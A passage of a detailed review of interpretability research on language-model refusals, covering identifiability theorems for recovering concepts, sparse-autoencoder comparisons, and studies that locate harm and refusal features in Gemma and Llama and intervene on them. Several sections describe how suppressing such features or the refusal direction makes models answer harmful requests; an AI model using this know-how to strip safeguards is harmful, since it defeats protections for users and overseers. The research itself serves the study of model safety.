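Each equation is linear, so with enough of them we can solve for ẑ as a linear function of z. (Constant terms in the predictor would add the b.) Goyal and colleagues take this argument from *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022). Earlier, *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) used a similar argument to prove a theorem on when two classifiers with the same predictions must have linearly related representations.

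Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues assumed that the mixed concepts were statistically independent in order to separate them. That would be a poor assumption for refusals, because dangerous topics and harmful intentions tend to occur together. The second assumption in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* replaces independence with one-coordinate differences.

Theorem 2 states that, with both assumptions, the encoder recovers the concepts up to order and scale. Suppose that training finds a true one-coordinate pair, which differs by an amount β in concept r, and that the encoder represents the difference as an amount γ in coordinate s. Write e_r for the vector with 1 in position r and 0 elsewhere. Since ẑ = Az + b,

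γe_s = βAe_r.

Ae_r is column r of A, so column r has only one nonzero entry. If the same holds for every concept, and each concept has its own coordinate, A can only reorder and rescale the concepts.

The difficult case is when training settles on a false pair, like the high-income woman and the medium-income man. According to the proof, this would contradict the necessary condition, because one could then find prompts in the two classes that do not differ in the chosen coordinate. The income example has no such prompts, since high-income people are at −1.06 or −0.35 on the first rotated axis and medium-income men are at 0.35. So this step of the proof fails here, and choosing the right axes depends on which pairs of classes the objective covers.

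Theorem 2 adapts a proof from *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022). The method in that paper uses observations of the same scene before and after each change, such as images of several balls before and after one of them moves, so it avoids the difficulty of working out which observations belong together.

Theorem 1 also requires the predicted probabilities to be exactly right. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that if every input has a single label, two models can both predict the labels with arbitrarily small error and still have representations that are far from linearly related. Their construction rearranges the clusters of inputs and the weights for the labels together, so that each input still best matches its own label. They also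 found trained image classifiers that perform similarly well but have dissimilar representations.

Their result matters here because Theorem 1 applies only approximately to this data. Each prompt belongs to exactly one behaviour class, but a logit-linear model with finite weights never gives any class a probability of exactly 1. In practice, the encoders may agree more than the worst case suggests, since Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar representations in synthetic tests.

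### How many concepts the classes can reveal

The proof of Theorem 1 also limits how many concepts can be recovered. With m classes, subtracting the reference class leaves m − 1 equations, and recovering d coordinates, one per concept, takes at least d independent equations. There must therefore be more classes than concepts (m > d), however many prompts are used. Sorting replies into refused and answered can reveal at most one concept, and separating ten concepts would take at least eleven classes.

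Having enough classes does not guarantee recovery either. *All or None* (2024) gives a counterexample with three labels and two coordinates, where the labels have weights (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Subtracting the first from the others leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which both lie along the second coordinate. The first coordinate adds the same amount to every label's score, so an encoder could output any value for it without affecting the probabilities. The paper adds a cosine wave to this coordinate, and the predictions stay the same.

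The refusal study by Goyal and colleagues also uses three classes and two coordinates. The classes are high, medium and low probability of refusal, so a linear predictor with a constant term for each class could sort prompts into them using one coordinate. The second coordinate therefore need not represent anything the model uses. Next-token prediction is much less restrictive because there are far more tokens than coordinates. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand coordinates. Grouping the replies into three classes discards most of that variety.

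With only three classes, one-coordinate differences are also easy to produce. If the classes form compact clusters that do not lie on a line, an affine map can always move the clusters to the corners of a right-angled triangle whose short sides run along the axes. Two of the three pairs of classes then differ in only one coordinate, whatever the true concepts are. Finding such differences with three classes and two coordinates is therefore weak evidence for the second assumption. Four classes and two concepts, as in the income example, give a stricter test.

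Other assumptions can change these requirements. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues prove that a single prediction task can be enough if the concepts are independent and their distribution meets further conditions. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, drop the logit-linear form and instead require the classes to be sufficiently diverse.

### Whether refusals fit the assumptions

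One model described earlier refuses only if the topic is dangerous and the user asks for instructions, and another refuses if either of two concepts is present. If the only classes are refused and answered, swapping just one concept in either model can move a prompt from one class to the other. Neither concept in either model therefore meets the necessary condition, although both affect refusals.

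Dividing prompts into more classes by refusal rate can make the concepts recoverable without labels if they affect that rate differently. Suppose the model refuses 5% of prompts with neither concept, 30% with only a dangerous topic, 60% with only a request for instructions and 95% with both. These rates define four classes, and for each concept, some pair of classes differs only in that concept. For example, the 60% and 95% classes differ only in whether the topic is dangerous.

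But if each concept alone led to refusal half the time, prompts with either one would fall into the same class. Swapping either concept could then move a prompt between neighbouring classes, and again neither would qualify. Such interchangeable triggers are quite plausible for refusals. Joad and colleagues found that directions from different kinds of refusal had nearly the same effect on refusal rates, which is at least consistent with interchangeable triggers.

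Concepts that always change together cause a different problem. Suppose every harmful request in the data is illegal and every harmless one is legal. No two prompts then differ in only one of these concepts, but the encoder can still represent the joint change with a single coordinate. That coordinate would look like one concept, and a researcher might label it "harmfulness" without noticing that it also represents illegality.

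Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio show that if each change affects a block of several concepts and the blocks do not overlap, their method separates the blocks but leaves the concepts within each one mixed. In their example, moving one ball at a time both horizontally and vertically separates the balls from each other, but not a ball's horizontal position from its vertical position. The method can separate more concepts when blocks overlap. For example, if harm changes with illegality in some pairs of prompts and with alarming vocabulary in others, the method can isolate harm because it is the only concept the two blocks share. This requires knowing which changes affect the same block, and the concepts in a block must not always change in the same proportion.

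In tests on images of balls, the average correlation between recovered and true positions was 0.98 to 0.99 when each change affected one coordinate. It fell to 0.71 to 0.87 in one set of tests where changes affected blocks of coordinates.

The logit-linear assumption may also fail for refusals. It implies that a concept changes the log odds between two classes by the same amount regardless of the other concepts. For example, a user's statement that she is a nurse might make a model more willing to answer a question about drug doses but have no effect on a request about explosives. The assumption could still hold if the concept were "relevant professional context" instead of "nurse", so whether it holds depends partly on which concepts the high-level model contains.

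Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the one-coordinate assumption is hard to verify for a given model or dataset. They take the concepts from their refusal study as a sign that the assumption suits natural data. This reasoning is partly circular, because the training objective rewards one-coordinate differences and, with three classes and two coordinates, can usually produce them even if the assumption is false.

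## Tests of the recovery method on known causes and on refusals

Goyal and colleagues tried their method on three kinds of data. In the first, they created both the concepts and the data. The second combined real biographies with simulated behaviour. Only the third used a language model's own behaviour, namely its refusals, and nobody knows the true concepts behind them.

### Synthetic data and how to score it

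For the synthetic tests, they generated 20,000 examples, each with two or three random numbers as its concepts. They assigned the examples to behaviour classes in a way that satisfies the one-coordinate assumption. With two concepts, the classes have the same layout as in the income example.

They then hid the concepts by mixing them into a longer list of numbers. In the simplest case, the list contained sums such as 2z₁ + z₂ and 3z₁ − 2z₂, while harder cases used powers, products and sines. A small neural network stood in for the language model and turned each list into activations. The method had to recover the concepts from these activations and the class labels.

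Two simpler methods served as baselines. One trains the bottleneck only to reconstruct its input (autoencoding), without using behaviour. The other also predicts the behaviour class but lacks the contrastive term, so its training objective does not favour the true axes over rotated ones.

Four scores, each with a maximum of 1, compare the learned coordinates with the true concepts. Informativeness measures how well the coordinates together predict the concepts. Disentanglement is high if each coordinate reflects only one concept, and completeness is high if a single coordinate captures each concept. The fourth score, the mean correlation coefficient, is the highest average correlation that can be obtained by pairing each coordinate with a concept.

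Disentanglement matters most here. Suppose a fraction p of a coordinate's importance is for predicting one concept and the remaining 1 − p is for predicting the other. With two concepts, the standard formula is

D = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

averaged over the coordinates, with more weight on the important ones. An even split gives 0 and a pure coordinate gives 1. The scale is demanding near the top, since a split of 90% to 10% scores only 0.53 and it takes about 98% to 2% to reach 0.86.

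The method scored between 0.89 and 1.00 on disentanglement in all six synthetic tests (three kinds of mixing, each with two and with three concepts). The baselines scored between 0 and 0.54, although their informativeness was 1.00 in all but one case. They kept the information about the concepts but mixed it across coordinates, as the theory predicts when the contrastive term is left out.

The correlation score shows a smaller gap. In the hardest test, with three concepts and non-linear mixing, the method scored 0.89 and the better baseline 0.86. This score can be fairly high even when the concepts remain mixed. If two independent concepts have equal variance and a 45-degree rotation mixes them completely, each coordinate still has a correlation of 0.71 with each concept.

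Some of the harder tests are also easier than they sound. In one non-linear test with two concepts, the list of mixed numbers includes z₁ itself and 4z₂. In the other, it includes z₁ + 3z₂ and 2z₁ + z₂, which are enough to work out both concepts with simple algebra. The stand-in network scrambles the numbers again before they reach the method, but the original mixing does little to hide the concepts.

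A larger limitation is that the classes were designed to satisfy the one-coordinate assumption. The experiments support the method's working when this assumption is true, but they don't test what it returns when two concepts are interchangeable triggers or always change together. Either could easily happen with refusals.

### Real biographies with simulated behaviour

The second test used 20,000 biographies from BiasBios, a public dataset that labels each one with the person's gender and occupation. Goyal and colleagues divided the occupations into high, medium and low income by men's median salaries in US government statistics. They then simulated answers to the question of whether each person earns six figures. Only gender and occupation level affected the simulated answers, which produced the four classes of the income example.

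The activations came from three language models that processed the biographies, but none of the models answered the question. The test therefore shows whether the method can find two relevant concepts among everything a model represents about a biography, but not whether the model uses those concepts to make decisions.

The table gives disentanglement, with informativeness in brackets.

| Model | Autoencoding | Autoencoding and prediction | Full method |
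|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | 0.01 (0.57) | 0.18 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.99) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.01 (0.57) | 0.06 (0.83) | 0.80 (0.97) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 (0.49) | 0.05 (0.84) | 0.86 (0.98) |

Autoencoding scored poorly even on informativeness, because two numbers can't hold a whole biography and nothing in its training favored keeping gender and occupation. Adding prediction recovered much of the missing information but left the two concepts mixed. For Llama-3.1-8B, its disentanglement of 0.05 corresponds to a split of about 63% to 37% between the concepts, compared with 98% to 2% for the full method.

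The encoder mostly found the true axes. The proof of Theorem 2 does not guarantee a result this good, because one of its steps fails for these four classes.

The way they chose the encoder's settings may explain part of this success. They searched over four depths and four widths and kept the combination with the highest disentanglement on validation data. If some settings led to the true axes and others to rotated ones, the search would have kept those that led to the true axes. Computing the disentanglement score requires the true concepts, so someone studying an unknown behaviour could not run such a search. The synthetic tests are reassuring on this point because they used a fixed encoder size and the prediction-only baseline still did far worse.

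There is also little evidence on how stable the results are across training runs. The significance tests compare five parts of the test data, so they measure variation between biographies, not between separately trained encoders. A method that identifies the concepts should return the same axes, apart from order and scale, each time it is trained successfully. Retraining it several times would test this directly.

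### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

Goyal and colleagues also checked whether existing sparse autoencoders separate gender from occupation level. For each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, they tested two autoencoders from the public LlamaScope set, one with about 32,000 features and one with about 128,000.

It isn't obvious how to compare thousands of features with two coordinates, so they tried several ways. One used all the features. Another kept only the two that best predicted the behaviour class, which is the closest match to their own method. A third used the true labels to pick the best single feature for gender and the best for occupation level, to estimate how well any two features could do. The table shows the highest disentanglement at any layer, with the informativeness at that layer in brackets.

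| Features used | 32,000 features | 128,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.68 (0.96) | 0.68 (0.97) |
| Two best for predicting the class | 0.49 (0.56) | 0.66 (0.54) |
| Best one for each concept | 0.76 (0.62) | 0.73 (0.59) |

All of these values are below the full method's 0.86, even though they come from the best layer in each case. The average over layers was much lower for the two features that best predicted the class, at 0.08 for the smaller autoencoders. When the researchers instead kept enough predictive features to reach an informativeness of 0.95, disentanglement never exceeded 0.46.

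They suspect that the features are finer than the concepts. An autoencoder might, for example, represent Einstein with separate features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The last row of the table fits this explanation. A feature for doctors would indicate occupation level and little else but would miss lawyers, so two such features would score well on disentanglement and poorly on informativeness.

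This also makes the comparison somewhat unfair. The researchers built the "high-income occupation" category from salary statistics, and there is no particular reason to expect a sparse autoencoder trained on general text to have a single feature for it. Their own method used behaviour labels based on this category. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a direct comparison is limited because sparse autoencoders are not trained to predict the behaviour. The comparison suggests that a researcher who wants the few concepts behind one behaviour will have trouble picking them out of a general dictionary, but it does not show that the dictionary's features describe the activations badly.

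### The refusal case study

The third experiment applied the method to refusals by Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers assembled 500 prompts of each of three kinds:

- Harmful prompts, in equal shares from four collections: MaliciousInstruct, HarmBench, AdvBench and TDC2023.
- Pseudo-harmful prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones, from OR-Bench.
- Harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general set of instructions.

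The researchers estimated the model's probability of refusing each prompt from phrases common in its refusals, such as "I am sorry" and "I cannot". They then clustered the prompts into three behaviour classes with high, medium and low probability of refusal. The encoder learned to compress each activation into two coordinates using only these classes, without labels for which prompts were harmful, pseudo-harmful or harmless.

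After training, Goyal and colleagues plotted every prompt by its two coordinates and coloured the points by whether the prompt was harmful, pseudo-harmful or harmless. With autoencoding alone, the three groups overlapped. Adding prediction separated them into clusters, but the harmful and pseudo-harmful clusters differed in both coordinates, as did the pseudo-harmful and harmless clusters. With the contrastive term, each of these differences lay along a single axis. They interpreted the first axis as harmfulness and the second as topic, and they report the same pattern for Qwen-7B.

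The names make intuitive sense. Harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts both mention alarming subjects, but only the harmful ones ask for something harmful. Pseudo-harmful and ordinary harmless prompts are both safe, but differ in how alarming their subjects are. If the model tracks these two properties separately, an alarming subject alone would raise the probability of refusal, which could explain over-refusal.

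### Whether the axes are harmfulness and topic

None of the four scores can be computed here because they all need the true concepts. The evidence for the two names is the position of three groups of points on a plot. The researchers don't report reading prompts from different parts of each axis, or checking whether the first axis also ranks harmful prompts by severity. Joshi and colleagues, whose co-author Dhanya Sridhar also worked on this method, warn that this kind of naming can impose a meaning on arbitrary clusters, for example in topic modelling, which groups words that occur together.

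"Topic" is an odd name for a single number, because subjects such as banking, chemistry and cookery have no natural order and can't all be represented on one axis. A name like "sounds dangerous" would fit the plot equally well and would describe a property that can vary along a line. It would also lead to a different prediction, that an alarmingly worded question about cookery should move along the axis.

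The alignment with the axes is also weak evidence, since three compact clusters can nearly always be arranged this way. The researchers fixed the number of coordinates at two in advance. If Llama's refusals also depend on another concept, such as whether the user asks for instructions or only for an opinion, this design would have missed it or blended it into one of the two axes.

A much better test would add harmful requests that sound innocuous, such as a friendly request for a letter that pressures an elderly relative into changing a will. The study's existing prompts are harmful and alarming, alarming only, or neither. If the axes mean what their names imply, the new prompts should score like the harmful group on the first axis and like the Alpaca prompts on the second. The three existing groups can't test the names as well, because they can be arranged to suit almost any pair of names.

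Withholding the prompt labels strengthens the design, but less than it seems to. Goyal and colleagues find it notable that the encoder separated the three kinds of prompts after learning only from refusal probabilities. This separation would be unsurprising if the model usually refused the harmful prompts, sometimes refused the pseudo-harmful ones and almost never refused the harmless ones, because the refusal classes would then nearly match the withheld labels. The exceptions are more informative, such as pseudo-harmful prompts that the model was almost certain to refuse. If these still lay with the other pseudo-harmful prompts, the encoder would have found something beyond the probability of refusal. The plots mark both the kind of prompt and the refusal class, but the paper doesn't give the number of prompts in each combination.

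The source of the prompts is a more serious problem. The harmful prompts came from four attack collections and the pseudo-harmful ones from OR-Bench, so any axis that separates the two kinds also separates their sources. Differences in length, phrasing or sentence form could produce the same plot. The classes carry this information indirectly, because a prompt's source predicts whether the model will refuse it. Finding the same pattern in Qwen-7B doesn't help much, since both models were given the same prompts. Goyal (2026) notes in the thesis proposal *Disentangling Internal Factors and Mechanisms for Interpreting and Steering Language Model Behavior* that it is often unclear whether a direction reflects a robust mechanism or a heuristic specific to one dataset, and the refusal study can't distinguish between these either. Pairing harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts that match in length,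 phrasing and form would remove much of the ambiguity.

The encoder settings are another weak point. The refusal data had no true concepts to score against, so the researchers reused the settings that had worked best on the biographies. The biography dataset had 20,000 texts in four classes, whereas the refusal study had 1,500 prompts in three classes and trained on 1,050 of them. Settings that separate gender from occupation in the larger dataset may not separate the causes of refusal in the smaller one.

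The method needs no concept labels, but it still relies heavily on human judgement. People picked three kinds of prompts that already differed in harm and in apparent danger, set the number of concepts, tuned the encoder on a problem with known answers and named the results. Joshi and colleagues argue that supervision enters interpretability research in general through the design of a method and the interpretation of its output, even when the training data has no labels. They still consider this line of work useful because it makes clear which assumptions to check. Those checks have not yet been done for refusals.

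### The missing intervention

Causal differentiating concepts are defined by what happens when a concept changes, but the refusal study is observational because Goyal and colleagues never change one. In the version submitted for review, they report no intervention on either recovered axis and leave steering to future work. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, doesn't mention an intervention either.

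This gap matters more because the encoder reads the final layer, just before the model computes its output probabilities. A coordinate that predicts refusal there may represent the approaching words "I am sorry" rather than the judgement that led to them. If so, the first axis would be closer to "about to refuse" than to "harmful", and the two would look alike on these prompts if the model refused most of the harmful ones.

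Intervening on the harmfulness coordinate would not be straightforward, because the encoder compresses thousands of numbers into two. Many different changes to an activation would raise the coordinate by the same amount but could have quite different effects on the reply. A researcher would need a rule for choosing among them, such as copying the relevant part of the activation from a real prompt that scores higher. Changing an earlier layer would also be more informative than changing the last one, because the rest of the model could then respond to the new value.

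Two of the same researchers, Goyal and Daumé, did later intervene on over-refusal in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), but they used directions learned from labelled prompts instead of the axes recovered here.

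## Interventions on sparse features across harm categories

A sparse autoencoder supplies candidate concepts before anyone has chosen a behaviour to explain, but there are too many to test one by one. The dictionaries that Yeo and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B have 32,768 features per layer, or about a million across the model's 32 layers. Testing each feature separately would take about a million runs of the model for every prompt. Researchers therefore use gradients to estimate how much each feature matters, and intervene only on the few with the highest estimates.

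### Tracing the refusal direction to earlier features

Adding or removing the refusal direction changes whether a model refuses, but this leaves open how the model computes the direction from the prompt. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for an answer in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. They took the refusal direction r from layer 15, at the last token before the reply, and measured how far the activation x at that point extends along it:

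R = x · r

Lee and colleagues then computed the gradient of R with respect to the activations at layer 5, which gives the rate at which R changes as each activation changes. If g is the gradient at one token and dᵢ is the direction of feature i in the dictionary, then g · dᵢ estimates how much R would rise if one unit of the feature were added at that token. They summed this score over the prompt's tokens and looked at the features with the highest and lowest totals.

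They wrote three harmless prompts that they thought were close to the border between refusal and compliance. Gemma answered all three, including "Develop a strategy for hugging a person". For this prompt, the five features with the highest gradient scores suggested a sinister reading of the hug, with labels about pornography, sexual violence, control over others, the verb "pursue" and military operations. Features that suggested a friendly reading, with labels about social gestures, farewells and greetings, were among the lowest.

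Next, they added single features to the activations at layer 5, only at the prompt's tokens and at about the highest strength recorded for each feature. Adding the pornography feature made Gemma refuse and say it could not produce sexually explicit content. Adding the refusal direction also made Gemma refuse, but it gave more general reasons, such as consent and cultural differences. With a "scam" feature added, Gemma responded to a question about getting a client to pay for a service by refusing to explain how to scam people. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on R.

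These cases are good evidence that the refusal direction responds to more specific concepts in earlier layers. They are weaker evidence about what causes refusals in ordinary use, because the score g · dᵢ doesn't depend on whether feature i is active on the prompt, and Gemma answered the hugging prompt until the researchers intervened. The experiment shows that a strong pornography feature would be enough to cause a refusal, but not that any natural refusal happened this way. The reasons Gemma gave are also weak evidence by themselves, since a model can begin a refusal before it produces a justification.

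Lee and colleagues describe the study as preliminary. They chose layer 5 arbitrarily and don't claim that three hand-written prompts are representative. They also suspect that the gradient would be less informative for prompts the model already refuses, because the refusal signal may be near its maximum.

### Estimating an indirect effect from a gradient

Attribution patching adds the missing information about how active each feature is. It estimates the indirect effect of a feature from its strength on two prompts. If the strength is a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, then replacing a with a′ changes the output measure m by approximately

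(∂m/∂a)(a′ − a).

The derivative plays the same role as the score g · dᵢ, but a feature that is equally strong on both prompts now gets an estimate of zero, even if the gradient is steep. According to *AtP* (2024), producing estimates for every component takes only two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes all the derivatives.

Attribution patching assumes that the output changes linearly, which is often untrue of refusals. Suppose the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e^(−a)), where a is the strength of one feature, and that a is 5 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one. The model refuses the harmful prompt with probability 0.993. The curve is nearly flat there, with a slope of 0.0066, so attribution patching predicts that replacing 5 with 0 would lower the probability by about 0.03. The actual drop is 0.49, from 0.993 to 0.5.

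In their work on grammar, Marks, Rager and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024) reduced this problem by averaging the derivative over ten evenly spaced points between the two strengths, a method called integrated gradients. In the example above, this gives an estimated drop of 0.55, much closer to the actual drop. Yeo and colleagues used the same correction.

How well the estimates match exact interventions depends on what researchers patch:

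- *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components and found a weak match (R² = 0.27).
- For attention heads in Gemma-2-2B on a factual recall task, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the average error for the five most important heads was 52% of the range of true effects. Integrated gradients lowered it only to 41%.
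- For sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang found correlations above 0.999 between estimated and exact effects. Marks and colleagues also found the estimates accurate for most features, though too low in the earliest layers.

The results for features are encouraging, but they come from grammar and name tasks in small models. A chat model that is almost certain to refuse is a harder case. It is therefore reasonable to use the estimates to shortlist features, provided that real interventions follow.

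### Narrowing the search around the refusal direction

Yeo and colleagues had to adapt attribution patching to refusals. The method compares activations token by token, so the two prompts must be similar in length, and few harmful requests have closely aligned harmless counterparts. They instead ran the same harmful prompt twice, removing the refusal direction from the model's activations the second time. They measured the output as the probability of the first word of the resulting reply minus the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal.

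This is convenient, but it changes what the scores measure. The second run shows how strong each feature is when the refusal direction is absent, which may differ from its strength when the request is harmless. Suppose a feature in an early layer responds to weapons and helps to activate the refusal direction later. If the feature's own direction is perpendicular to the refusal direction, removing the refusal direction may leave the feature's strength unchanged. Then a′ − a is zero, and so is the feature's score, even though it contributed to the refusal.

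Relying on a single word caused another problem. When Yeo and colleagues searched Gemma's whole dictionary, many of the top features concerned things like creativity and programming syntax. These may affect which word begins the reply without having anything to do with harm or refusal. So they first kept only the ten features in each layer whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction, which left 260 candidates in Gemma and 320 in Llama. They then ranked these using attribution patching and kept the top 20. Selecting ten from every layer, instead of the most similar features overall, gave early-layer features a chance to be included.

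This two-step search found features that affected refusals more reliably than three simpler searches, which used only similarity to the refusal direction, only attribution patching, or only the difference in a feature's strength between harmful and harmless prompts. Similarity alone worked on Llama but not on Gemma. Strengthening the features from the two-step search also made both models refuse harmless instructions, so the effect ran in both directions.

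Intervening on the two-step features lowered Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 62% to 60%. With the features chosen by difference in strength, accuracy fell to 23%. The two-step features' effect on refusals is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of general damage to the model's abilities, at least in Gemma. Llama's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell by about four percentage points.

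The restriction to aligned features has a drawback, which Yeo and colleagues partly acknowledge. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model's harm direction was nearly perpendicular to the change in activations that accompanies a refusal, with cosine similarities of at most 0.10 at every layer. If Gemma and Llama are similar, the restriction excluded some of their most important harm features from the candidate pool.

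### Features shared by seven harm categories

To find out what the selected features do, Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for each of the seven CatQA categories that the models usually refused: illegal activity, child abuse, hate and violence, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, and adult content. They averaged the scores over the prompts in each category, which gave one set of 20 features per category.

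Seven features appeared in every category's set for Gemma, and 10 did for Llama. Yeo and colleagues call these features common. Each category's set also had 13 other features for Gemma and 10 for Llama, which they call specific. Joad and colleagues also found a core of features shared across 11 kinds of refusal.

An overlap this large is not a coincidence, because random sets of 20 from the same pools would almost never share even one feature across seven categories. But the categories also had the same refusal direction, the same markers around the prompt and the same first word in the output measure, any of which could contribute to the overlap.

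"Specific" is also a loose term, because a feature counts as specific even if it appears in six of the seven sets, or ranks 20th in some categories and 21st in another. Yeo and colleagues report that several of these features recur across categories, with labels such as "violence", "legal terminology" and "consequences".

In the first test, they intervened on either the shared or the specific features, held the other group at its original strengths, and used the HarmBench classifier to check whether the model gave a harmful answer. In every category, the shared features had a much larger effect than specific features from other categories. More surprisingly, they also had a larger effect than the category's own specific features. On fraud prompts, for example, the features found in all seven categories mattered more than the other features found for fraud. Llama's specific features had little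 effect on their own, while Gemma's had somewhat more.

Yeo and colleagues conclude that the specific features represent particular kinds of harm and influence refusals indirectly, by activating the shared features. In later experiments they call the specific features "harm features" and the shared ones "refusal features".

Llama's result is less informative than it appears, because the test measures only the direct effect of the specific features on refusals. Holding the shared features at their original strengths blocks any effect that passes through them. The measured effect should therefore be close to zero if the specific features act only through the shared ones, as proposed, but also if they don't influence refusals at all. Gemma's result suggests that some of the specific features' influence bypasses the shared ones.

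The selection method also favours the shared features. Yeo and colleagues chose features using the same prompts on which they evaluated them, because they were comparing search methods, not testing whether the features generalised. So when they tested a category, they had already used its prompts to select the shared features, but not the features specific to other categories. A fairer test would identify shared features from six categories and try them on the seventh.

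The comparison within a category avoids this problem, since both groups come from the same prompts. But a feature has to reach the top 20 seven times to count as shared, and perhaps only once to count as specific. The shared features therefore probably had higher attribution scores, so a larger effect doesn't show that they play a different role. Comparing shared and specific features with similar scores would help settle whether they do.

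Neither group accounts for every refusal. Even intervening on all 20 features had relatively little effect for adult content and child abuse. The search may have missed features that matter for these categories, or other features may have taken over. Similarly, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* reports redundant features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed.

### From harm features to refusal features

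The second test checks whether the specific features influence the shared ones. Yeo and colleagues suppressed a category's specific features and measured the shared features at the markers after the request, where they are most active. If A is the shared features' normal activation and A′ is their activation after the intervention, the suppression rate is

(A − A′)/A.

For example, a fall from 10 to 5.2 gives a rate of 0.48. As a control, they intervened on random sets of features, each 100 times as large as the specific set. They also recorded how far the probability of "I" fell. The results below are averages over the seven categories.

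| Model | Suppression of shared features: specific set | Suppression of shared features: random set | Fall in probability of "I": specific set | Fall in probability of "I": random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Suppressing the specific features roughly halved the activation of the shared features in both models. This shows that Llama's specific features do have an effect, which the first test had left uncertain. Suppressing the random sets had much less effect, but it still lowered the activation of Llama's shared features by 19%, so part of Llama's 51% reduction may be a general response to disturbance.

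The random sets are a weaker control than their size suggests. Yeo and colleagues scaled each feature's strength, which leaves inactive features at zero, and nearly all features are inactive at any given token. In a dictionary that uses 50 of its 32,768 features at a time, for instance, a random set of 1,000 would contain only one or two active ones. The specific features came from a search for features that matter on these prompts, so the random intervention may simply have changed the activations less.

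Overlapping directions could also cause some of the suppression. A change to a specific feature stays in the residual stream, so if a shared feature in a later layer has a partly similar direction, its encoder will pick up the change directly, even if the model computes nothing in between. Both groups of features tend to point partly towards the refusal direction (average cosine similarity is 0.23 for shared features and 0.19 for specific ones), whereas random features do not.

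The candidates that passed the similarity step but failed the attribution step would make a better control. They point in similar directions, and researchers could pick those about as active as the specific features. If suppressing these had much less effect on the shared features than suppressing the specific features does, overlap and the size of the intervention would no longer be plausible explanations.

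Even with better controls, the test would show only that the specific features affect the shared ones. The first test shows that the shared ones affect refusals. To show that the specific features affect refusals through the shared ones, researchers would need to suppress the specific features, return the shared ones to their normal strengths in the same run, and see whether the refusal comes back. Combining the two existing tests can't replace this experiment. One held the shared features fixed and counted harmful answers, while the other let them vary and measured the probability of "I", so their results are not on the same scale.

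Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature*, call this procedure downstream rescue, and they also raise a concern about the strength of interventions. They studied a feature in Gemma 2 2B that other researchers had linked to the model declining questions about people or films it doesn't know. They found that the feature could control this behaviour, but that its natural variation explained little of it. Setting the feature to a high but natural value changed the rate of such replies by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Pushing it beyond any value they had observed raised the rate by 12 points.

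Yeo and colleagues also set features to values that the encoder never produces on real text. Their results are therefore evidence that these features can control refusals, but it remains unclear how much they contribute to ordinary refusals, though it may be a lot. Che and Li found that setting the refusal direction to a natural value raised refusals by 29 percentage points. In a very small model, they also found that copying the natural values of 147 grammar features from one sentence to another reproduced about 95% of the difference in verb choice. A similar test for refusals would set the specific features to the values they have on a closely matched harmless request.

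### Whether the two groups are harm and refusal

Yeo and colleagues named the groups by how many categories their features appeared in. They sensibly avoided sorting the features by their automatic labels, which can be wrong, but the number of categories doesn't determine what a feature represents either.

A general concept of harm would be active on fraud, violence and every other category, so it would be included among the "refusal features". The chain might then run from particular harms to harm in general, and the decision to refuse might come later or in features that the search missed. Both tests would give the same results in that case, because all seven categories contain only harmful requests that the models usually refuse.

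The labels don't show which interpretation is correct. Many of the refusal features that Yeo and colleagues list concern caution, safety or the need for approval, which would suit either. One of Llama's is labelled "themes related to violence and the consequences of conflict", which sounds more like harm, and another is about advertising. But "legal terminology" is an odd label for a harm feature. Yeo and colleagues suggest there may be a longer chain, from harm to legality to consequences to refusal, but they did not test it.

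Some refusal features may only determine the reply's opening word. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a feature that promotes "As", a common opening for refusals in the model it studies. The feature was active on every refusal, but also on 49% of the wrong answers. A search based on the probability of "I" would tend to select features of this kind, and they would appear in every harm category. Suppressing one could change the reply considerably without revealing why the model had refused.

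*Decided Upstream, Written Late* provides some independent support for the proposed order. In its multilingual model, the difference in harm between refused and answered requests was clearest at layer 9, while the change accompanying refusal kept growing, from 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18. The size of this increase is hard to interpret because activations often grow with depth anyway, but the difference in timing fits a chain from harm to refusal.

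### Dictionaries trained on base models

The autoencoders are another source of uncertainty. Their developers trained them on base models, which have not yet been taught to follow instructions and decline requests, but Yeo and colleagues applied them to chat models. A concept that arose only during the later training might have no feature of its own in these autoencoders.

They checked this by training Gemma's autoencoders further on chat conversations, in five layers that contained many of the selected features. The original and retrained autoencoders preserved the model's predictions about equally well on harmful prompts. The retrained ones reconstructed the refusal direction more accurately, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 between the reconstruction and the direction itself, compared with 0.86 for the original ones. A similarity of 0.86 leaves about 26% of the direction's squared length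 outside the reconstruction (1 − 0.86²), compared with 4% at 0.98.

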